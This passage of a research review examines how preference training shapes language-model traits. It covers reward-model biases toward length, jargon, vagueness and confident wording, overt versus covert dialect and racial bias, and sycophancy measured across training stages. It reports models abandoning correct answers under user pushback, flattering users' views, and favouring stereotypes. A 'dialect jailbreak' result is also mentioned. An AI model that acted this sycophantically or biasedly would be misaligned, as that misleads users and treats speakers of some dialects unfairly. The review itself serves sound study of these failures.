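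The paper's hypothesis is that raters under lasting strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper includes no measurements of raters. It proposes an audit and uses invented numbers to show why collecting more labels might not help. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this advantage.

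Working under the same conditions could also lead raters to make similar errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much independent information as 48 unconnected people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters. One of their main predictions, that a preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material, can only be tested with companies' private records.

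### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study, comes closest to separating the three failures. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and a different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most. False statements and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it by much less.

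The low weight on false statements may mean that the people who gave overall scores missed the errors, or that they saw them and did not care much. The design cannot show which, because a different group of people looked for the errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone by instructing models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way, without showing the crowd workers these instructions. They also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. The crowd workers reported fewer false statements than the researchers did, so they missed some even when asked to look for them. They missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer false statements than ordinary ones, but the crowd workers thought they contained more.

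These workers only had to say whether an error was present, not how much it mattered, so indifference cannot explain this result. The tone affected what they detected, which makes it a substitute cue. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the "experts" were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing. The cautious instruction also changed the content as well as the tone, since those answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, although the researchers left refusals out of the main comparison.

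The crowd workers' general impression of an answer also affected which errors they marked. When the researchers paired a question with an answer to a different question, workers reported more false statements in the answer, although its facts were no worse. Collecting a separate rating for each kind of error therefore does not guarantee that workers judge each kind separately. Agreement between workers was lowest for false statements, at 0.64 (where 1 is perfect agreement), and highest for refusals, at 0.94.

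Answers that seemed more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may raise scores, or good answers may seem more assertive to people.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Length was one of the first substitute cues to attract attention. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that answer length correlated with the labels in preference datasets. This could be because raters like length or because longer answers contain more useful content.

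*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of answers separately from their content. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote them again without the feature, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39% of the time.

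How often the models disagreed with people varied widely by trait. The models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs and chose the jargon-heavy and vague versions much more often than people did. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, roughly half the time, while the AI judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

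People in this experiment could evidently tell that many of the vague answers were worse, so the reward models' preference for vagueness cannot come only from people's inability to notice it. But vagueness is easier to spot when two answers differ in little else. Answers in an ordinary comparison differ in many ways, so the people who labelled the reward models' training data may have missed the vagueness that these judges noticed.

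Counting wins can also make a slight bias look large. In a sample of that training data, when only one answer in a pair had jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, this corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.18. A reward model that adds 0.18 to every answer with jargon will choose the jargon version in 100% of otherwise equal pairs, even though its bias is no stronger than the one in the data. Heavy optimization pressure can magnify the same small advantage in the trained model.

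Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have gone too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and two versions of the right answer, one concise and one padded. An older model from the open project OpenAssistant did no better than chance at choosing the concise right answer over the wrong one, but often chose the padded right answer. Several newer models were instead more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the right one was padded. All five also favoured answers in certain positions when the options appeared as a list.

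Current reward models can also have opposite biases. In *reward-lens* (2026), one reward model penalised confident wording and heavy formatting while another rewarded both, although the test used only two pairs of answers for each trait. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test made from Chatbot Arena votes in which a user rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. These votes show that users do not always choose the longer answer, and a reward model that always scores the longer answer higher gets them wrong.

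Human ratings also differ between datasets. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), arena votes did not appear to favour politeness, unlike ratings in other datasets, and did little to encourage less harmful answers. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* examined six widely studied datasets and found that five to ten simple concepts, such as writing several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the preference signal in each.

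Raters respond to substance as well as appearance. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that choices on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured clarity, thoroughness, accuracy and conciseness. The researchers attribute this partly to the site's many weak models and technical questions. A user needs few surface cues when one answer is plainly wrong. Such cues probably matter more when both answers look competent and the remaining errors are hard to find.

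### Raters and expressed uncertainty

Expressions of doubt can make an answer more honest but less attractive. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, an early analysis, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for phrases such as "I'm not sure" and found them in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases of strong certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common among rejected answers. The raters therefore slightly favoured plain statements over both. The OpenAssistant reward model, which had learned from these datasets, separated the three styles much more sharply. Its average scores were 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings that expressed certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones.

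Raters' slight bias against hedged answers may have been reasonable when they could not check whether an answer was correct. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models to express how certain they were, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones.

Fein and colleagues ruled out this explanation by scoring the same answer with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A wrong answer should score at least as well with the hedge, which makes it less misleading. All five reward models scored the direct version significantly higher. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. This is one of the clearer cases of a substitute cue, since the answer itself stayed the same.

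AI judges have a similar bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a Llama 3 judge favoured GPT-4o over a weaker model in 58.6% of cases. This fell to 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored written answers to job interview questions. All seven gave hedged answers lower average scores than confident ones, by 0.41 to 1.30 points.

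People also react to hedges, sometimes with good results. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read messages from a worker following instructions to place puzzle pieces, and judged whether the moves were right. The worker placed only 36% of the pieces in these puzzles correctly.

| What participants saw | Average perceived correctness (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted |
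|---|---|---|
| Generic messages | 77.6 | 78.3% |
| Messages describing the move | 67.3 | 57.1% |
| Hedged messages | 56.1 | 36.4% |
| The board itself | 53.7 | 30.1% |

Hedged messages helped people reject wrong moves almost as well as seeing the board did. In a further test, where the hedges depended on a measure of the worker's own uncertainty, people accepted 50.2% of wrong moves.

Better raters would not necessarily solve the problem this creates for preference training. People rated the hedged messages lower because they took the warning seriously. A model trained to raise those ratings would learn to leave the warning out, even though nobody had been careless or disliked honesty. However, the participants rated correctness, and they might have answered differently if asked which message was more useful. A rater who later learned that the move was wrong could also give the hedge credit.

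Other studies of how users respond to hedging give mixed results. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate but made users less willing to act on the model's answer. It also cites an experiment with science news in which disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect. Removing hedges carries a risk, because people treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants decided from the opening words of an answer whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty.

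### From a biased rating to a trained model

A bias in ratings or in a reward model is not enough to predict what a trained model will do. By the covariance formula, that also depends on the starting model's answers and on what else in those answers affects their scores.

Early comparisons of models suggested that preference training increases confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that a base model and an SFT model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while a related model trained with RLHF did the reverse. Yet the preference datasets they examined did not favour expressions of certainty, so those ratings would not have predicted the change. Hosking and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. They call this only preliminary evidence for an effect of RLHF, because the models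 also differ in other ways.

A more direct test, however, found no change in confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model, on scores from one of the reward models that had preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones in Fein and colleagues' audit. After 600 steps, the chat model's stated confidence still averaged 0.80, and its accuracy on trivia questions had not changed either. It may have had little room to become more confident, since it was already a finished chat model.

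When the researchers also deducted points for length, stated confidence rose to 0.84 and trivia accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. Both versions of the training used the same reward model, so no one could have predicted from its bias against hedging which version would make the model overconfident.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether removing a bias from a reward model will improve the model trained with it, because the outcome also depends on the starting model. They cite an experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest score on a standard benchmark produced the weakest model.

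## Overt and covert social bias before and after training

Bias is overt when a model shows it towards a group that the prompt names, and covert when it shows only in indirect tasks or in response to cues such as dialect. A rater will almost certainly mark down an answer that calls Black people lazy, but has little chance of noticing that a model suggests lower-status jobs for people who write in a Black dialect, because that pattern appears only when someone compares many answers. Researchers can measure both forms in the same model, so social bias lets them compare a visible trait with a hidden one more directly than tone or length does.

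### One message in two dialects

In "matched guise" experiments, sociolinguists play people recordings in two dialects and ask them to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave to adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word.

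The score for an adjective x is the average, over all pairs of tweets, of

log [ P(x after the African American English version) / P(x after the standard version) ]

A score of 0.1 means the dialect makes the adjective about 10% more likely. The researchers also used 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, because speakers of different dialects tend to write about different things. The results were similar. To measure overt bias, they replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White".

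The adjectives come from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans said which traits typify various ethnic groups. In most of the 12 models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives tied to the dialect were less favourable than any those studies had recorded for African Americans, and most resembled the answers from 1933. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialect or bad spelling could not explain the result.

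In hypothetical decisions, the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the prompt specified first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

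### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), which OpenAI trained with RLHF, to find out what human feedback changes. Favourability runs from −2 to 2. Stereotype strength measures how much more closely the model associates the group with the 1933 stereotypes than with other adjectives.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change |
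|---|---|---|---|
| Overt favourability | −0.221 | 1.047 | Yes |
| Covert favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | No |
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |

(The first figure follows the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The journal version lacks the minus sign, which the reported test statistic requires.)

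When the prompt named Black people, GPT-3's top five adjectives included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "imaginative". When the prompt used dialect instead, GPT-3's list included "dirty", "ignorant" and "stupid", and GPT-3.5's included "lazy", "aggressive" and "dirty".

Each of these averages rests on only nine prompts, so the lack of a significant change in covert bias does not show that it stayed the same. The reported means and spreads are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 in covert favourability to a rise of about 0.6. Even a rise of 0.6 is less than half of the overt improvement, so the conclusion that overt bias improved more is fairly secure. Whether covert bias became stronger is much less clear, because the range includes changes in both directions. The paper is right that human feedback "exacerbates" the discrepancy, but the gap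 grew because overt favourability improved.

The two models differ in more than human feedback. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model, trained on code as well as ordinary text, and also used supervised fine-tuning. Any of these changes could have affected the stereotypes.

RoBERTa and T5, two older models without preference training, already showed a similar gap. Their overt stereotypes were more positive than any recorded in people, and their covert ones were more negative. Hofmann and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to filtering of training text, which removes open racism because people can recognise it. Preference training may therefore have widened a gap that earlier stages of training had created.

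### Word associations in Llama 3

Sun, Mao and colleagues (*Aligned but Blind*, 2025) used a more closely matched pair of models, Meta's Llama 3 70B base model and the Instruct model Meta made from it. They wrote 9,232 prompts modelled on psychological tests of implicit bias. In an implicit prompt, they gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and asked it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. In the matching explicit prompt, they asked whether the model agreed that black is more related to one of the objects and white to the other. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or words for guilt and innocence.

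The researchers counted how often the model linked "black" to the negative word. An unbiased model should do this about 0% of the time on the explicit prompts, where it can reject the statements, and about 50% of the time on the implicit prompts, where it has to choose.

| Prompt | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |

On these figures, implicit bias increased with training. However, a base model that agreed and disagreed at random would also score about 50% on the explicit prompts, so part of the fall in explicit bias may come from learning to answer such questions at all. The rise in implicit bias may partly reflect greater consistency. The researchers recorded only each model's most likely answer, so a slight lean that grew stronger in training could turn 64% into 91%, much as a reward model that scores jargon only slightly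 higher can choose the jargon version every time.

The result also depends heavily on the words "black" and "white". When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the Instruct model linked the Black names to the negative words only 38.5% of the time, which is below chance. When the prompt said to treat black and white purely as colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as without that instruction. The test may therefore mostly measure the gloomy associations of the colour black. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. That is a defensible standard for judging offensive output, but it makes 91.4% a poor estimate of how the model would treat a Black person.

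### A safeguard that ambiguous words do not trigger

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause inside the smaller Llama 3 8B models. While a network processes a word, it computes numbers, called activations, that represent the word in its context. The researchers copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a new prompt, where they asked the model whether a masked word referred to race or colour. They measured how much the copied activations raised the probability of "color" relative to "race".

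In the Instruct model, the activations for "black" and "white" favoured colour by 0.188, almost as much as activations from prompts that specified colour (0.189). Activations from the names favoured race by 0.345. In the base model, the activations for "black" and "white" were close to neutral, leaning towards race by 0.022. Post-training seems to have made the model less likely to represent an ambiguous "black" as a race.

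The researchers then restored the racial meaning in two ways. Replacing the activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial cut it to 42.4%. Fine-tuning only the early layers worked equally well and also lowered explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. When they fine-tuned every layer or only the late ones, the model gave no definite answer about 17% of the time.

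Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has a safeguard against racial bias, but that it works only when the model represents the topic as race. This differs from the claim that raters overlook covert bias, which implies that biased answers appeared in the comparisons and raters let them pass. A safeguard tied to the topic of race could develop even with perfectly attentive raters, if most of the training prompts about race named it openly. In that case, more careful rating would do little to reduce covert bias, while training on prompts with indirect cues might reduce it a lot.

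The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. The 8B Instruct model gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, compared with 8.13% for the 70B model, so the internal analysis comes from a model whose safeguard barely worked even on explicit prompts. The target answers in the 431 examples also discussed racial disparities, so the model may have learned to respond cautiously whenever "black" and "white" occur together, as well as learning what the words mean.

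### Which stage of training changes the bias

In these comparisons, "alignment" means all training after the base model. Meta combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO for Llama 3, and Sun and colleagues did not test the stages separately. Olmo 3, an open model family, has public checkpoints from each stage, which several groups have used.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) examines hiring decisions. In the Olmo base model, the coefficient for Black applicants was small but significant, at 0.020. It was −0.004 after SFT and −0.002 after DPO, neither distinguishable from zero. Age bias became significantly worse during SFT and hardly changed during DPO, so both measures changed mainly before preference training began.

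*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found a similar pattern for gender. Olmo 3's odds of inferring that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after the last stage, which uses automatically checkable rewards. On a logarithmic scale, SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the total shift and DPO for about a sixth. The model inferred women more often across occupations, but the base model's stereotypes about which jobs are female persisted. Checking only how often women appeared would have shown a clear change but missed these stereotypes.

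In other comparisons of training methods, SFT also had the larger effect. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) put three base models through five training sequences. Most measures of social bias ended up about the same. The explicit measure varied the most, and its largest changes generally came after SFT. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that post-training hardly changed which layers of Olmo 3 7B held the neurons linked to bias.

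One result does fit the claim about preference training specifically. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which additional preference optimization reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. Together with the Olmo results, this suggests that preference training can produce the split between explicit and implicit bias but is not the only stage that does. SFT involves no comparisons between answers, so raters' choices cannot explain the split there. But people write or select the example answers, and they could overlook the same things as raters.

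### Stated identity in newer tests

Weeber and colleagues gave people and eleven base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral families the same survey questions. Each question described a person whose characteristics varied at random, so the researchers could isolate the effect of each one. German participants acting as landlords were 0.21 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to invite a trans woman to view a flat than to invite an otherwise identical man. The Llama 70B base model showed nearly the same penalty, 0.18 points, while the instruction-tuned version favoured trans women by 0.05 points. In a hiring task, the Llama and Mistral models were more likely to hire African American than White applicants.

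The researchers suspect that words such as "trans" trigger approved responses, and they looked for bias in two other tests. In BBQ, the model gets questions that a short text doesn't answer, such as which of two people did something wrong, and is scored on whether its guesses follow a stereotype. Weeber and colleagues write that base models showed more bias on BBQ than tuned ones, but their scores vary by model family. Tuning cut the overall bias score from 12.0 to 4.3 in Qwen 8B and from 10.9 to 3.7 in Qwen 14B. It raised the score from 2.3 to 8.6 in Llama 8B and from 2.2 to 11.9 in Mistral, and left Llama 70B at 6.1. Some base models' low scores may partly reflect erratic answers, since random guessing produces no consistent bias.

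In the other test, models continued the openings of Wikipedia articles. All of them wrote more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans, but the difference was smaller in the tuned models. This is one of the clearer findings against the claim, because training reduced a form of bias that can be seen only by comparing many texts.

### Task format in commercial models

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven more recent models on nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, caste and accent. They used about 45,000 prompts across seven tasks, ordered from explicit to implicit. The average scores do not support their main conclusion, that safety training leads models to resist stereotypes in explicit tasks while reproducing them in implicit ones. The scores below are the share of stereotypical choices among the prompts that a model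 answered, so 0.5 means no lean.

| Model | Explicit tasks | Implicit tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4.1 (reasoning) | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Grok-4.1 (non-reasoning) | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Four of the seven models chose stereotypes more often in the explicit tasks. Scores differed much more between individual tasks than between the explicit and implicit groups. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when judging which of two sentences was more plausible. On two implicit tasks, it scored 0.99 when filling in a blank and 0.15 when choosing how a story continued.

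The word-association task has the model assign roles "based on common societal perceptions" rather than its own judgement, so a model that accurately reports a prejudice scores as biased. The plausibility task always puts the sentence about the marginalised group first, so a tendency to choose the first or second option would distort the score.

The refusals are better evidence that the bias has a visible and a hidden form. On caste, the models refused 8.7% of fill-in-the-blank prompts that used an insulting description, such as "polluted", and 1.0% of those that used a flattering one, such as "pure". For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. When the models did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group for both kinds of description. Insulting a low caste and reserving praise for a high one express the same ranking, but people more readily recognise the insult as prejudice.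 Kumar and colleagues did not test base models, so they could not establish whether training created the difference.

### Dialect in newer models

Dialect bias has persisted in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-generation model from OpenAI rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate. The gap generally grew when a model saw both versions side by side, as it might when ranking job applicants. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found covert dialect bias in ten models from several parts of the world. The direction of the bias could depend on the setting. A formal variety of Nigerian English did best when models assessed tenants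 and worst when they assessed neighbours and roommates.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that stating which dialect a tweet was in made the bias larger, the opposite of what the GPT-3.5 results would suggest. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked about the tweet's content. A safeguard triggered by "Black" may not be triggered by "AAVE", the usual abbreviation for the dialect. If so, bias can go uncorrected even when the prompt includes an explicit label, if that label is unfamiliar.

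*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested how models treat their users, rather than how they judge people in a text. It asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Some prompts stated the user's identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and others were written in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Only Gemma declined any requests. It was 7.5 percentage points more likely to decline for a user who claimed to be Black than for one who claimed to be White. The researchers estimate that it almost never declined requests in dialect, which they call a "dialect jailbreak".

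The raw counts suggest a simpler explanation for most of this gap, which is that Gemma was more evasive when users said they were Black. Nearly all of the 1,743 failures were evasive replies, such as a request for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals. Out of about 2,200 prompts in each condition, Gemma gave evasive replies 630 times to users who said they were Black, 116 times to requests in African American English, 95 times to requests in standard English with no stated identity, and 16 times to requests in Singlish. Compared with standard English, Singlish reduced evasive replies, but African American English did not. Responses to dialect were also slightly more negative in tone, by 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish, on a measure built from probabilities between 0 and 1.

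These studies show that covert bias still exists in preference-trained models. They do not show that the contrast with overt bias is as sharp as in GPT-3.5. Neither Kondapally and colleagues nor Haq and Saldías compared models before and after training.

### From associations to decisions

A model that assigns a high probability to "lazy" after a tweet in dialect will not necessarily reject the writer's job application. Hofmann and colleagues found harsher adjectives and decisions in the same models, so some connection is plausible. But the only evidence in the imaginary trials was a tweet, and the "verdict" was whichever of two words gained more probability. A real case file contains much other evidence that could outweigh dialect. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 covered only the adjectives, so it does not show whether human feedback changed the decisions.

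Word associations seem to be an even weaker guide. In Llama 3 70B, the bias in the word task disappeared when names replaced colours, and an employer would normally see names. In the Olmo hiring decisions, the difference for Black applicants also disappeared after SFT. The dialect results are more worrying for practical use, because an applicant's writing reaches the model and side-by-side ranking seems to strengthen the bias.

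### What raters had the chance to judge

None of these studies varied what raters could see or checked whether raters had approved biased answers. They can show that overt bias fell while covert bias did not, but not that raters' attention caused the difference. Hofmann and colleagues point instead to the lack of examples in common feedback datasets that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If raters never compare such answers, they cannot overlook the bias in them, and covert bias changes only through what the model generalises from other examples.

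A suitable experiment would start from one SFT checkpoint and include prompts in both dialects. One group of raters would judge answers singly, as usual, while another would also see how the model had answered the same request in the other dialect. If covert bias fell only with the second group, the likely cause would be the raters' limited view. If it fell with both groups, the likely cause would be the missing prompts. Kondapally and colleagues came closest to testing coverage when they fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. Bias fell for some traits when the model rated tweets singly, but did not fall consistently when it rated them side by side. This suggests that direct training can reduce covert bias, at least partly.

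Raters may also introduce their own bias. Haq and Saldías cite work by Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored them lower than texts in mainstream English. Because these scores rate the dialect of an answer rather than the people who speak it, training on them gives a model an incentive to avoid the dialect but doesn't train it to respect its speakers.

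## Sycophancy measured at each stage of training

The studies of social bias often found the largest shift at SFT, before the model had learned from any comparison of answers. Researchers blame preference training for sycophancy more often than for any other trait. The usual explanation is that raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their choices teaches the model to agree. In 2026 several groups tested this by measuring the same open models at each stage of training, and their results conflict.

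### How preference training came to be blamed

Perez and colleagues ran an early test of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In each prompt, a user describes their background and their beliefs about politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model to choose between two positions. Choosing the one that fits the user counts as sycophantic. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the test showed that large models were already sycophantic after pretraining, and that RLHF neither increased the tendency nor removed it. Later, Wei and colleagues also found sycophancy in Google's large base models, and more of it after instruction tuning, but the blogger nostalgebraist found little or none in OpenAI's base models.

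The case against preference training draws mainly on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants were more positive about a poem or argument when the user claimed to like it or have written it. They gave up correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative wrong guess reduced accuracy by up to 27%. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet if asked.

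All five assistants had already been trained on human feedback, so these tests could not show which stage caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues therefore analysed 15,000 human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward difference of only about 0.24.

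The researchers also wrote prompts in which users stated 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to one that explained the error. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The crowd workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, whereas users rating answers to their own questions might.

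The results of optimizing against that reward model are less often cited. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced sycophancy on two of three measures: agreeing with wrong guesses and repeating wrong attributions. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model gave biased feedback and repeated wrong attributions more often, but it was already sycophantic before that stage. Sharma and colleagues concluded only that human preferences were "likely" part of the cause.

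### Three model families, three tests

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that later papers repeated the explanation without testing it against earlier stages. They measured sycophancy in SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, three model families with a published checkpoint from each training stage. For preference training, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with DPO, and SmolLM3 with a close relative of it.

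Three existing tests measured sycophancy. In the rebuttal test, the model answers questions in mathematics or medicine, and a user then disputes the answer with arguments that escalate from a simple objection to a cited source. The score reflects how often the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. The opinion test uses the prompts from Perez and colleagues, on which a score of 50% would mean no lean towards the user. The social test scores the model's advice for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

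| Test and model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttals, Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
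| Social, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social, Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in another four and left one unchanged. In every comparison, the SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training.

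The 92% figure understates how much preference training sometimes contributed. On the opinion test, Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the DPO checkpoint, and DPO accounted for 7.2 of those points, more than a third. Still, the table shows that sycophancy can increase before preference training begins. Comparing an SFT model with a finished one can also mislead, because later stages can add to the score. Olmo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after DPO, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

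Yang and colleagues then searched the training data for sycophancy. They took the average difference in a model's activations between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to the opinion prompts, and measured how strongly training examples produced the same pattern. SFT and preference examples scored about equally in SmolLM3, preference examples scored higher in Olmo 3, and SFT examples scored higher in Tülu 3. Because the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT as during preference training, the researchers conclude that most of the models' exposure to sycophancy came from SFT.

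Counting exposure to sycophancy suits SFT, but preference training depends on whether the chosen answer scores higher for sycophancy than the rejected one. The chosen answer scored higher on average in all three families. The score may reflect tone as much as sycophancy, since the highest-scoring datasets had many words like "glad" and "fun".

Much of the SFT data in these recipes came from leading commercial models, which had already been through preference training. If those models had learned from raters to flatter, an open model could pick up the habit by imitating them and show it at the SFT stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results locate the change within each open model's training, but open checkpoints cannot show whether human preferences caused it indirectly, through the commercial models.

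### How firmly a model holds its answer

Yao and colleagues think part of the dispute comes from measurement. A model changes its answer only when a suggestion outweighs the model's confidence, so a count of changed answers mixes the strength of the suggestion's influence with the firmness of the original answer. They separate the two on multiple-choice questions, where they can read the probability of each option directly:

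gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A flip happens when the suggested answer becomes the model's choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and the user adds, "I think the answer is Sydney." With invented numbers, a base model and its trained descendant might respond like this:

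| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra before the suggestion | 60% | 97% |
| Sydney before the suggestion | 20% | 1% |
| Gap before | 1.10 | 4.57 |
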